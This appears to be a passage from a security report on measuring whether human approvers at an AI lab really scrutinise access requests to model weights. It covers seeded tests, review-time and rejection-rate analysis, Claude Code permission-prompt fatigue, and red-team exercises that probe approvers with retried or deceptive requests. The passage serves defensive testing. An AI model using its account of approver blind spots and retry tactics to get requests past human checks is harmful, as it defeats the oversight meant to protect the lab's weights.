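The estimate is rough because there were so few joint misses. An approximate 95% interval for *r* runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the approvers are probably not independent, but the data don't support much more than that. Because of the correlation, the lab also learns less from two votes on one request than from votes on two different requests. For estimating the individual miss rate, these 144 votes provide about as much information as 107 votes on separate requests.

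The lab can learn more by reading the seven joint misses than by estimating the correlation more precisely. If five were requests from people who had left the project, the approvers share a blind spot, and a third approver with the same portal would probably share it. If the seven have nothing in common except that they were hard, better training or more time may help. The lab should also assign pairs at random. Otherwise it can't tell whether two approvers miss the same requests because they always get the same kind.

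### Estimating how many real bad requests got through

Seeded requests may also help estimate how many real bad requests the approvers missed. The method comes from the software engineer Harlan Mills, who suggested planting known errors in a program before somebody tests it. The share of planted errors that the tester finds then indicates what share of the real ones they have found. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces the idea to wildlife research, where biologists mark some fish, release them and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the formula, which for access requests is

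real bad requests = (all bad requests caught × seeds planted ÷ seeds caught) − seeds planted

Suppose approvers catch 15 of 20 seeded requests and 6 real bad ones, so 21 in all. The formula gives (21 × 20 ÷ 15) − 20 = 8 real bad requests. Approvers caught three quarters of the seeded requests, so the 6 real ones they caught are presumably three quarters of the real total, and 2 got through.

This estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. Even if the catch rate were exactly 75%, approvers could plausibly catch 6 real bad requests when the queue held anywhere from 6 to 11. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) gives correct confidence limits for Mills's method, but these limits account only for chance variation in sampling.

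The method's main weakness is its assumption that seeded and real bad requests are equally hard to catch. The Air Force report concedes that this "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", because some errors are found at once and others are hard for anyone to find. A tester then finds mostly the easy errors, and the formula estimates only the number of those. If approvers catch 75% of the seeds but only 30% of real bad requests, the 6 real ones they caught came from a total of 20, and the other 14 got through.

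Real bad requests are probably harder to catch than seeded ones. The control team can write only defects it has thought of, and it picks those that policy clearly forbids. An attacker can choose the hardest case. Airport screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of the real objects used in covert tests. The report proposes sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each category. This works for bugs that somebody has found and can grade, but a category in which approvers catch nothing gives no estimate.

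The report credits M. Hyman with a version of Mills's method that needs no seeds. Two people search separately, and the overlap between what they find is used to estimate how much both missed. Suppose one approver rejects 8 real bad requests, the other rejects 9, and 6 of these are the same. The estimated total is 8 × 9 ÷ 6 = 12. They found 11 between them, so the estimate implies that one got past both. If approvers tend to miss the same requests, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, which applied such models to software inspections, these models are known for extreme over- and underestimates.

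Neither version works for the invented lab, which expects about one real bad request a year. If its approvers catch none, the estimate is zero whether there were no such requests or three. Mills's method is more useful for common, mostly honest faults, such as requests for longer access than policy allows. Even then, somebody has to read the rejections and decide which requests were really bad.

### Labs with few requests

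A lab with tight controls may get only 10 requests a month. If one request in fifty were a seeded test, the lab would run 2.4 tests a year and need about 25 years to reach 59.

The lab can pool results over several years, but not for long enough to solve the problem. Three years would give it about 7 tests, and even if approvers caught them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 35%. Pooling also hides changes in the catch rate. If approvers caught all 36 seeds in one period and 29 of 36 in the next, the combined catch rate would be 90%, although the recent rate is only 81%. The lab should start a new count whenever it replaces several approvers or changes the form, the policy or the tools.

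The lab would get results faster if more of the requests were tests. If a quarter were, it would have 30 tests a year and could reach 59 in two years. In a small lab, though, the control team would soon run out of employees to name as requesters, and approvers would come to expect tests. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, so approvers may do better when tests are frequent than when they are rare. The measured catch rate would therefore reflect real scrutiny only while the lab keeps seeding tests at the same rate.

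The lab can also replay old requests in an exercise that approvers know is a test. It takes 40 past requests, plants defects in 20 of them and has each approver vote separately on all 40. With four approvers, one afternoon produces 80 votes on bad requests, and every pair of approvers has voted on the same 20, which gives a better estimate of the correlation. The exercise still includes only 20 different bad requests, so the result depends heavily on which defects the lab chose. The control team also has to save copies of the staff list and other records as they were at the time of each request, or approvers will find discrepancies that the team didn't plant.

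A declared exercise measures whether approvers can find defects when they know there are some to find. They are paying closer attention, so the catch rate is probably higher than on an ordinary day. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If most approvers miss a defect while looking for it, they will almost certainly miss it in their normal queue.

A small lab could combine denser seeding with a yearly exercise, but it should report the results separately. Suppose approvers catch 19 of 20 bad requests in the exercise and 4 of 7 in the live queue. The combined rate would be 23 of 27, or 85%, even though they caught only 57% of the tests they weren't expecting.

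## What rejection rates and review times can and cannot show

A lab needs months to run enough seeded requests to be useful, but it already has thousands of real decisions in its log. Managers may therefore be tempted to judge approvers by how often they reject requests and how long they take to review them.

In the earlier example, bad requests were so rare that the invented lab's yearly total of rejections could not show whether its approvers caught any. More favorable assumptions barely help. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, three times as many as before, and approvers wrongly reject only 1% of proper requests instead of 3%. By the earlier formula, approvers who catch 90% of bad requests reject 1.09% of all requests, and approvers who catch none reject 1.00%. On 3,600 requests a year, that is about 39 rejections compared with 36.

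Chance alone moves a yearly total of 36 rejections by about six in either direction, so the lab would need about 14 years of records before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The false-rejection rate would also have to stay at exactly 1% throughout. If it rose to 1.1%, the lab would log three or four extra rejections a year, the same increase it would see if its approvers went from catching no bad requests to catching nine in ten.

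Reading the 39 rejections might show that three of the requests really were bad, but only seeded requests can show how many bad ones the approvers missed.

A lab can learn much more from rejection rates about common faults than about rare ones. Suppose somebody rechecks a random sample of requests as first submitted and finds that a fifth ask for longer access than policy allows. Suppose also that approvers reject about 1% of requests for other reasons. They would reject almost 19% of all requests if they caught 90% of the overlong ones, and about 1% if they caught none. If the logged rejection rate is 1%, they are approving nearly all the overlong requests.

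### A court that approved almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Official statistics showed that it approved more than 99% of applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, replied in two letters to Congress that the statistics counted only final applications.

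The government normally sends the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often phones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses. The staff then tell the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. If it drops an application that the judge was going to refuse, the statistics don't count a refusal.

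The court had just begun to count these changes. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted to it, not including corrections of typing errors. Walton admitted that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

The Japan Times' *U.S. spy court lists changes it forces in surveillance requests* (2013) described the new figure as a rebuttal to the critics, but CIO reported that the law professor Stephen Vladeck called the data "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was objecting to. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the letters could also support the charge that the court worked too closely with the government's lawyers. The court's staff met those lawyers as often as two or three times a week, though only once or twice a month in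 quieter periods.

An approver's questions can help a bad request succeed. An examiner at the nuclear regulator asked GAO's bogus company for a substantive change to its application, told it how to make the correction, and then granted the licence.

Since 2015, US law has required the federal courts to publish how many of these applications the court grants, modifies and denies. The figures appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives 2025 figures for both final and proposed applications. The government filed 254 final applications, 250 of which sought electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified eight. Of the 257 proposed applications, it granted 157 as submitted, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The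 court therefore changed or refused about 3% of final applications for electronic surveillance and 39% of all proposed applications.

The 39% is good evidence that somebody at the court reads the applications. But it doesn't show what share of faulty applications the court catches, because nobody outside the court knows how many of the 157 applications it left unchanged had faults it should have noticed.

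If a lab logs only final votes, its approvers will look more passive than they are. Suppose that in a year the invented lab's approvers pass 3,060 requests unchanged and 360 after the requester has narrowed the scope or shortened the duration. Requesters withdraw another 72 after an approver asks a question, and approvers reject 108. The rejection rate is 3%, but the approvers changed or stopped 15% of requests. To measure this, the lab has to save the first version of each request and every question, answer, change and withdrawal. If a seeded request's only defect is that it asks for 30 days when seven are permitted, and an approver cuts it to seven, the lab should count it as caught.

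The surveillance court also keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes on each application, so that the next judge can consult them if the government asks for a renewal. Notes like these are more useful for judging scrutiny than a count of changes, because a reader can see what the objection was.

A lab that deletes refused and withdrawn requests loses evidence of what its approvers object to, as happened with Utah's electronic search-warrant system. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed about 33,500 police applications to search people, homes, phones and other property, submitted between 2017 and 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. State agencies kept the text of refused and withdrawn applications for a few months at most, so the researchers could not see what the judges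 had objected to.

The system recorded repeated attempts, including one application that officers submitted 17 times. Several officers also told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. Approval rates differed widely between judges, with some approving nearly every application and others in the same district approving fewer than 80%. The system did not assign applications at random, so some judges may have received better ones. A lab can rule this out by assigning requests at random. A large gap between two approvers' approval rates then means that they apply different standards, but it doesn't show which approver is right.

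### Waiting, open and reading time

The "time taken" to approve a request can mean three things. Waiting time runs from submission until the approver first opens the request. Open time runs from then until the decision. Reading time is the part of the open time that the approver spends examining the request. For example, an approver might open a request submitted at 9:00 at 11:30, read it for two minutes, take a phone call and approve it at 11:42. The waiting time is then two and a half hours, the open time 12 minutes and the reading time two minutes. A log that records only the submission and decision times would show 2 hours 42 minutes, nearly all of it waiting.

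Utah's system is unusual because it records, to the second, when a judge first opens an application. The median open time was 3 minutes 3 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. Open time is the most a judge could have spent reading in the system.

A very short open time can prove that nobody read the whole document during that time. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a request to search at night without knocking, which contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Reading all of it in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, and the fastest speed de Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for in their comparison was 650.

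A judge who approves an application quickly may already know its contents. Leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions, about half of the applications that judges approved within a minute closely resembled another application. A judge who has just read an application about one suspect in a robbery may reasonably need less time for an application about the second. Before a lab concludes that an approver did not examine a request, it should look for an earlier version of the request, a near-copy or a conversation about it.

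This test works less well for access requests, which are often short. An approver skimming at 650 words a minute can finish a 150-word form in 14 seconds. If the form was all there was to read, an approval after 20 seconds doesn't show whether the approver read it. But 20 seconds is too short if policy also required the approver to check the staff list and read a 400-line script.

A long open time doesn't prove that the approver scrutinized the request, because they may have left it open while doing something else. The longest review in Utah lasted about 126 days. The mean for all reviews was 22 minutes 45 seconds, but it fell to about nine minutes when the researchers removed just 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours.

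The difference between a mean and a median may explain part of a dispute about the study. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports that the Utah Judiciary said its own data showed judges spending an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The Judiciary also said the researchers had not corrected errors it had pointed out in the study's data. A mean of 12 minutes and a median of three minutes can both be right, because a few very long reviews raise the mean and barely affect the median. A lab should report the median and the share of very short times.

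In Utah, judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse a request, compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expected to approve and finished quickly if everything looked normal. Typing a reason for refusing may also account for part of the difference.

Careful approvers should usually spend longer on longer documents. In Utah, the correlation between an application's length and its open time was only 0.07, though when the researchers allowed for other factors, every 600 extra words went with about one more minute of open time. Requests left open and forgotten can hide a real relationship in this kind of correlation, so a lab making the comparison should use ranks or medians, which a few extreme times can't distort.

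De Figueiredo and colleagues stress that nobody knows how long a proper review should take, so they had to read warrants to find out whether fast approvals were bad ones. Among 40 that judges had approved in a minute or less, one, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector, without naming the owner or a place. A lab can likewise have somebody else properly review the requests behind some of its fastest approvals. It should include some slower ones for comparison.

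### Rejecting without reading

Rubber-stamping can also produce rejections. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to refuse payment for medical tests and treatments. Software checked whether each procedure was on Cigna's list of accepted procedures for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

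According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can open a medical file and judge it in that time. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not explain what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine tests and that, because the reviews came after treatment, no patient went without care.

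If Cigna had judged these doctors' scrutiny by their refusal rate, they would have looked extremely strict. Appeals would not have corrected that impression, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient had to appeal as far as an independent reviewer, who found that his $350 blood test had been medically necessary. Researchers may also find it easier to reapply than to complain when a lab rejects a proper request, so a lack of complaints does not show that the rejections were right.

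### Permission prompts from AI agents

The newest figures on how people approve requests come from AI coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

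The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Users probably look at plans more closely, but they also have more reason to reject them, since someone who prefers a different approach can send back a safe plan.

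Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment that was in effect a seeded test outside a live queue. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

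The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That 5% is close to the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary work, so by then the testers may barely have been telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The comparison is only rough, because the testers and the users were different groups and the testers had no code of their own to lose.

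Nobody could have calculated the 13.6% catch rate from the approval rate. Even if one ordinary prompt in a hundred were dangerous, catching 13.6% of those would account for only 0.14 of the 3 percentage points of rejections. Users would have made the remaining rejections for other reasons.

Approval rates also leave out requests that no longer need a person's approval. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A lab should separately report how many requests were let through by a standing permission or preset policy.

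An approver in the invented lab votes about 50 times a month. Fatigue is unlikely at that volume, which some Claude Code users exceed in one session, but it could appear if AI agents start to file requests. To check for it, the lab can use its log to compare an approver's first few decisions of the day with later ones, and spread seeded requests over both.

### Other traces in the log

An access portal can record much more than votes and times, though each trace has innocent explanations.

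| Trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The approver never opened the linked script | The approver did not read it through the portal | Whether they had seen it elsewhere |
| The approver opened every linked record | The records loaded under that account | Whether anyone read them |
| Twenty approvals within one minute | There was no time to read between votes | Whether the approver had read all twenty first |
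| An approval at 3 a.m. | Somebody used the account at that hour | Whether the approver was on call or travelling, or an intruder had the account |
| Two colleagues approve all of each other's requests | Neither has refused the other so far | Whether any of the requests was bad |
| A requester waits for one particular approver | The requester is choosing who decides | Whether the choice is for leniency or expertise |

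Missing activity is usually stronger evidence than recorded activity. If a script was available only through the portal and the approver never opened it, they did not check it. A record that they opened it doesn't show that they checked it, because they may have closed it immediately.

A lab can also learn more by combining traces. Twenty approvals in a minute are harmless if the log shows that the approver opened each request and its attachments over the previous hour, but hard to defend if the approver opened only the list of requests, as former Cigna employees said the company's doctors did.

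An approval at night is mainly a reason to check whether the approver's account is secure. Utah judges take turns on call and handle urgent requests late in the evening, so some of their night-time approvals are routine. The lab should compare the time of an approval with the duty roster and the approver's usual hours.

Two approvers may never have rejected each other's requests by chance, so such a record is less suspicious than it looks. Suppose the invented lab's 12 approvers also file requests, and each rejects 3% of the requests they see. If two of them have cast 40 votes in total on each other's requests, there is a 30% chance that neither has rejected one (0.97⁴⁰). Twelve people make 66 pairs, so if every pair had cast that many votes, about 20 pairs would have no rejections by chance.

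How often one colleague reviews the same requester's requests is more revealing. If the software picks two of the other 11 approvers at random, each colleague should get about 18% of a requester's requests. If one colleague handles 60% of them, somebody is probably bypassing the random assignment. The lab should then find out how, and have someone else review those requests.

### When the measure becomes a target

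These measures work only while approvers have little reason to aim for a particular number. Suppose a manager worries about rubber-stamping and tells approvers to reject at least 3% of requests. If one in 1,000 requests is bad, the invented lab gets three or four bad requests a year, but the quota requires 108 rejections, so at least 104 of those must be proper requests. Approvers will reject requests for trivial errors, such as missing commas, or because they come from junior staff who won't complain, and they can meet the quota without catching any bad requests.

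A target for changes to requests would be just as easy to meet. Researchers would learn to ask for ten days of access when they need five, so that the approver can cut the request in half. In the log, the approver would appear to question requests vigorously, but the researchers would still get the five days they wanted.

Targets for speed push approvers the other way. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, a 2024 follow-up by Rucker and Armstrong, reported that Cigna tracked the minutes its staff doctors spent on each decision. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. In the part of the story republished by beSpacific, Day said some colleagues kept up by pasting in refusals that a nurse had drafted, which staff called "click and close". Day said speed also came to affect raises and bonuses, but Cigna said it did not use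 the scores to track individual doctors, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading* noted.

The pasted refusals also show the limits of asking for written reasons. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah's judges to explain in writing why they had approved each warrant. A specific reason, such as "the staff list shows her on this project until June", is useful because somebody can check it. But if the lab checks only that approvers entered some text, they can paste the same sentence every time.

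A minimum review time would do little good either. Approvers told to spend at least two minutes on each request can open it and answer their email in the meantime. If the portal locks the "approve" button for two minutes, the lab also loses its most useful evidence from review times, because it can no longer tell who would have approved after five seconds.

A lab can still use these records to choose which approvals to review again. It should also review a random sample, so that approvers can't avoid review by keeping their numbers ordinary. Reviewers should judge the approver on what the request contained and what the approver checked, and managers should not tie pay or promotion to rejection rates or review times.

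## Red-team exercises against the people who approve

In a red-team exercise, testers act as someone trying to steal the weights might, within agreed limits. They can find out who approves requests, choose when to ask and what reason to give, and change both and try again after a refusal. A seeded request, by contrast, has one fixed defect, and the test ends once the approvers reject it.

A catch rate on seeded requests therefore tends to overstate how well approvers would stop a capable attacker. No published study appears to have measured the gap, but a calculation can illustrate how large it could be. In the earlier example, the invented lab's approvers caught 90% of seeded requests. Suppose those requests were spread evenly over five kinds of defect, and the quorum missed 5% of each of four kinds and 30% of the fifth. The average miss rate is 10%, but an attacker who discovers the difference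 will use only the fifth kind and succeed 30% of the time.

An attacker can also try again. Let *m* be the chance that the quorum approves any one attempt, and *q* the chance that a rejection ends the attack, because somebody reports it and the security team locks the account. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

*P* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *q*(1 − *m*))

| Share of rejections that end the attack | Attacker succeeds if *m* = 10% | Attacker succeeds if *m* = 30% |
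|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 10% | 53% | 81% |

The formula assumes that *m* stays the same, although approvers may grow more suspicious after a refusal and attackers may learn from it. Even so, it shows that if approvers reject nine bad requests in ten but rarely report them, an attacker who keeps trying has about an even chance of getting one approved.

### How European banks run these exercises

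Banking has the most developed rules for such exercises. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red teaming), a framework for simulated attacks on the live systems of financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important firms to run similar tests, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Significant banks must run a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). According to supervisory guidance from the ECB (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU.

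A threat-led penetration test simulates a whole attack on a firm, including its staff and procedures, while an ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the firm first appoints a control team and decides which critical functions to test. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. An outside intelligence company then studies the firm as an attacker would and proposes scenarios based on real threats. The head of the control team picks at least three, and the testers have at least 12 weeks to carry them out.

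The staff who defend the firm, called the blue team, do not know about the test. The European Commission explains that if they did, they would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

The testers write a plan but don't have to stick to it. The ECB says the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook", and expects testers who meet an obstacle to find another way to the flag. The control team and the authority overseeing the test must approve changes to the plan.

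Testers have less time than real attackers, so they sometimes get stuck. The control team can then give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and record it. A leg-up should not switch off a security control or hand over the flag. A lab will probably need leg-ups too, because testers who spend 12 weeks failing to break into an employee's account learn nothing about the approvers. The control team could let them use a consenting employee's account. The exercise would then show whether approvers stop an attacker who already has an account, but not how hard it is to get one.

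These exercises take a lot of work. The time estimates in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) add up to about 410 to 950 hours for the head of the control team, spread over more than a year. An exercise against 12 approvers should take much less time, but a lab still could not run one every month.

### Setting the limits

In a test of approvers, the testers' objective can be to get the quorum to approve a request that policy requires it to reject. They should stop once the quorum approves. As with seeded requests, the release service withholds the key.

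The scope lists which approvers the testers may target and which systems and means of communication they may use. It might include the access portal, work chat and office phones, but exclude private accounts, homes and relatives. Each exclusion makes the exercise safer and less like a real attack, so the lab should write down what it left out. EU rules require financial firms to explain why they leave any critical function out of a test, and their management body must approve the scope.

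The lab also needs legal advice before anyone starts. The ECB lists activities that need legal review, including collecting employees' passwords and using false stories by email, by phone or in person. A contract with the firm's full consent settles many of these concerns, but a lab can consent only for itself. It can authorize an attack on its own chat system but not on an approver's personal email account. The written authorization should name the testers, the dates and the permitted actions, and the testers should be able to show it if somebody calls the police.

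The control team should be as small as possible and independent of both the testers and the defenders. At a lab, this rules out the approvers and their manager. At least one member needs to be senior enough to hear about security incidents as they escalate, or the control team may not learn that someone has detected the exercise.

RAND has called for outside red teams at AI labs. The banking rules also bar significant banks from using their own staff as testers, and require other firms to bring in outsiders for at least every third test. Internal testers already know how the firm detects attacks. At a lab, they may also know the approvers personally, which would be useful for simulating a dishonest employee but unrealistic for simulating an outside attacker.

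Testers can pressure people as well as deceive them, so the plan has to say how far they may go. The ECB says contracts should forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. The binding EU regulation's list of forbidden acts includes destroying equipment but not bribery or threats. The regulation does require the plan to set ethical limits on manipulating staff. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that the plan must explain how the testers will protect people's privacy.

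A lab could let testers say that a request is urgent, because approvers hear this in ordinary work and policy should tell them how to respond. Testers should not threaten an approver's job or use anything they learn about the approver's health, family, debts or immigration status. A real attacker might use these tactics, but the exercise cannot show whether approvers would withstand them.

The control team must be able to stop the exercise at any time, but it should not stop just because an approver has raised the alarm, since the exercise also tests the response to an alarm. The ECB tells control teams to let an escalation run unless it would harm the business or involve outsiders inappropriately, for example if the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or file a police report. A lab should also stop the exercise if an approver is visibly distressed, a manager is about to suspend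 an employee over it, or a real security incident begins.

### What to record

TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail. Within four weeks of the end of the active phase, the testers write a report covering both failed and successful attacks. The defenders then match it against their own records to show which steps they detected. Within ten weeks of the end of the phase, the two sides go through the attack together step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. This can reveal near misses that neither side would have recognized alone.

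For an exercise against approvers, the lab should record four outcomes and how long each took.

| Outcome | What counts | Time to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An approver rejects the request | From opening the request to the vote |
| Check through a second channel | An approver verifies the story by a route the requester did not supply, such as a number in the staff directory | From opening the request to getting an answer |
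| Escalation | An approver takes a doubt to a manager or specialist | From opening the request to raising the doubt |
| Report | Somebody tells the security team that the request may be an attack | From the first attempt to the report |

One approver may do all four, so the lab should record each separately. It should also record approvals and unanswered requests. Asking the requester a question in the chat where the request arrived does not count as a second channel, because an attacker who controls the account will answer it.

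In one possible exercise at the invented lab, the testers file a request on Monday at 10:00, and both approvers reject it by 10:40 because the reason does not fit the project. Neither tells anyone else. On Wednesday at 10:00 the testers file a new version with a better reason, and the software assigns it to two other approvers. One approves it after ten minutes. The other looks up the project's lead in the staff directory, calls them and learns that nobody on the project needs access. This approver rejects the request at 11:20 and reports it to security at 11:35.

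The quorum stopped both requests, but the first report came more than two days after the first attempt, which gave the testers time to improve their story. The second request fell only one vote short of approval. In the joint review, the Monday approvers might explain that they took the request for an honest mistake. The lab could then add a "reject and report" button to the portal, or have the software show approvers any earlier refusals for the same requester.

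### Testing for a dishonest approver

A deception exercise tests whether an approver mistakenly believes a false story. It does not test whether they would break the rules by knowingly approving a bad request, so a lab should not treat being deceived as evidence of dishonesty.

Police forces have tested officers' honesty since the 1970s, when New York began using undercover officers to stage opportunities for corruption. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) defines an integrity test as a simulation of situations officers meet at work, used to see whether they follow the law and department rules. In typical tests, a stranger hands an officer a wallet full of cash, or the testers leave valuables at the scene of a staged burglary. The Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* also describes planting false information in a database to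 see whether a suspected leaker passes it on.

A targeted test is meant to catch or clear someone already under suspicion. Random tests are mainly meant to deter, because any officer might face one.

New South Wales ran 90 targeted operations up to 1999. Officers failed 37% of them and passed 27%. Another 12% led to further investigation, and the remaining 24% were inconclusive or ended early. The failures led to 51 criminal charges, just over half of them against police officers. In New York, which used both kinds of test, 54 people failed in 486 tests in 2002, according to *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a brief from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that works on police reform. New South Wales tested only people it already suspected, so its higher failure rate does not show that its officers were less honest than New York's.

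A pass can also be weak evidence of an officer's integrity. In 15 of 40 random New York tests that reviewers examined in 1996, the officers apparently never noticed the bait. Some did not leave the patrol car. Officers were alone in only 18% of random tests in the first half of that year, compared with 67% of targeted ones, and an officer with a colleague watching has more reason to behave. A 1996 report by the consultancy KPMG found that the results of random testing did not justify its cost, and New York reduced the number of random tests.

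DCAF notes that New York officers reported many more bribe offers after the testing began. Some officers may have suspected that the offers were tests, but a police force benefits from the reports either way.

The main objection to integrity tests is entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. Defenders reply that a fair test gives the person a clear and equal chance to pass or fail, but this answers the objection only if the test's designers follow that rule. Leaving a wallet on a table follows it, but repeatedly pressing an officer to take a growing sum does not. Witnesses told the Parliament of Australia that Australian law has no defence of entrapment, but that courts may exclude evidence from a test that induced the offence.

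In a fair test at a lab, a colleague might openly ask an approver to grant a request that both know breaks policy. The colleague should ask once, offer nothing large in return, and accept a refusal. Having the approver's manager ask would be fair only if the approver could safely say no. Otherwise the test would measure fear of the manager as much as honesty.

Managers could also misuse these tests. Jim Torr of the Australian Federal Police Association described how corrupt senior officers might remove a junior whistleblower by sending "a few dirty emails" and dismissing the person for mishandling them. A lab should therefore require someone outside the approver's management chain to authorize each targeted test, based on written grounds for suspicion.

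Random integrity tests are harder to justify. Prenzler and Ronken (2001), in *Police Integrity Testing in Australia*, found that legal, ethical and practical concerns had kept Australian police forces from introducing random tests other than those for drugs and alcohol. A lab with only 12 approvers could not run enough tests to estimate how common dishonesty is. Most labs should probably use integrity tests only when they have a specific suspicion, and protect against dishonest approvers they don't suspect in other ways, such as assigning approvers at random.

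### What one exercise can prove

As with GAO's covert tests, one success shows that a path exists and justifies fixing it, but does not show how often the same approach would work. The report on the exercise should state what help the testers had, because a success that began with a borrowed account proves less than one that began outside the company.

An exercise in which the testers fail proves much less. They tried a few paths in a limited time, without bribes or threats, and another team might have thought of something else. Three scenarios are not a random sample of all possible attacks, but even if they were, three failures would rule out only success rates above 63%, by the earlier formula for clean records.

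When an approver rejects a red team's request, the reason can be more informative than the rejection. If the approver rejected it because the testers mistyped a model's name, more careful testers might have succeeded. If the approver uncovered the false story by phoning the project's lead, as policy requires for every request, the same check would stop many other false stories, provided that approvers always make it.

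After an exercise, the control team can turn each story that succeeded or nearly succeeded into several seeded requests and file them over the following months. The red team finds weaknesses the control team had not thought of, and the seeded requests then measure how often approvers fail to catch requests that exploit them and whether a fix has worked.

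## What testing does to the people tested

Approvers who know that some requests are tests may read every request more carefully, or they may come to resent the tests and the colleagues who run them. A lab that plants test requests may therefore change the scrutiny it is trying to measure.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007 Wolfe's team had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of bags. People again missed a considerably larger share of the targets when prevalence fell from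 50% to 2%, according to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021).

The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Bad requests are rarer still in the invented lab, where they make up one in 3,000 real requests, or about 0.03%.

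Signal detection theory treats an approver's readiness to object as a threshold, the amount of suspicion at which they act. Some proper requests look odd and some bad ones look ordinary, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. If bad requests are rare, an odd-looking request is probably innocent, and a reasonable approver will want more evidence before rejecting it.

Suppose each request gives an approver a suspicion score. Proper requests average 0 and bad ones average 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so *d′* is 3. Suppose also that the approver considers missing a bad request 100 times as costly as rejecting a proper one. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

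*t* = 1.5 + ⅓ ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 100*p*)

where *p* is the share of requests the approver expects to be bad and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share expected to be bad | Threshold | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 2.6 | 64% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 2.0 | 83% | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.3 | 96% | 10% |

The approver is equally good at telling bad requests from proper ones in all three rows. An approver who expects more bad requests catches more of them but also rejects more proper ones. An approver who judged all 300 of the lab's monthly requests would wrongly reject about one request in the first row and about 30 in the last.

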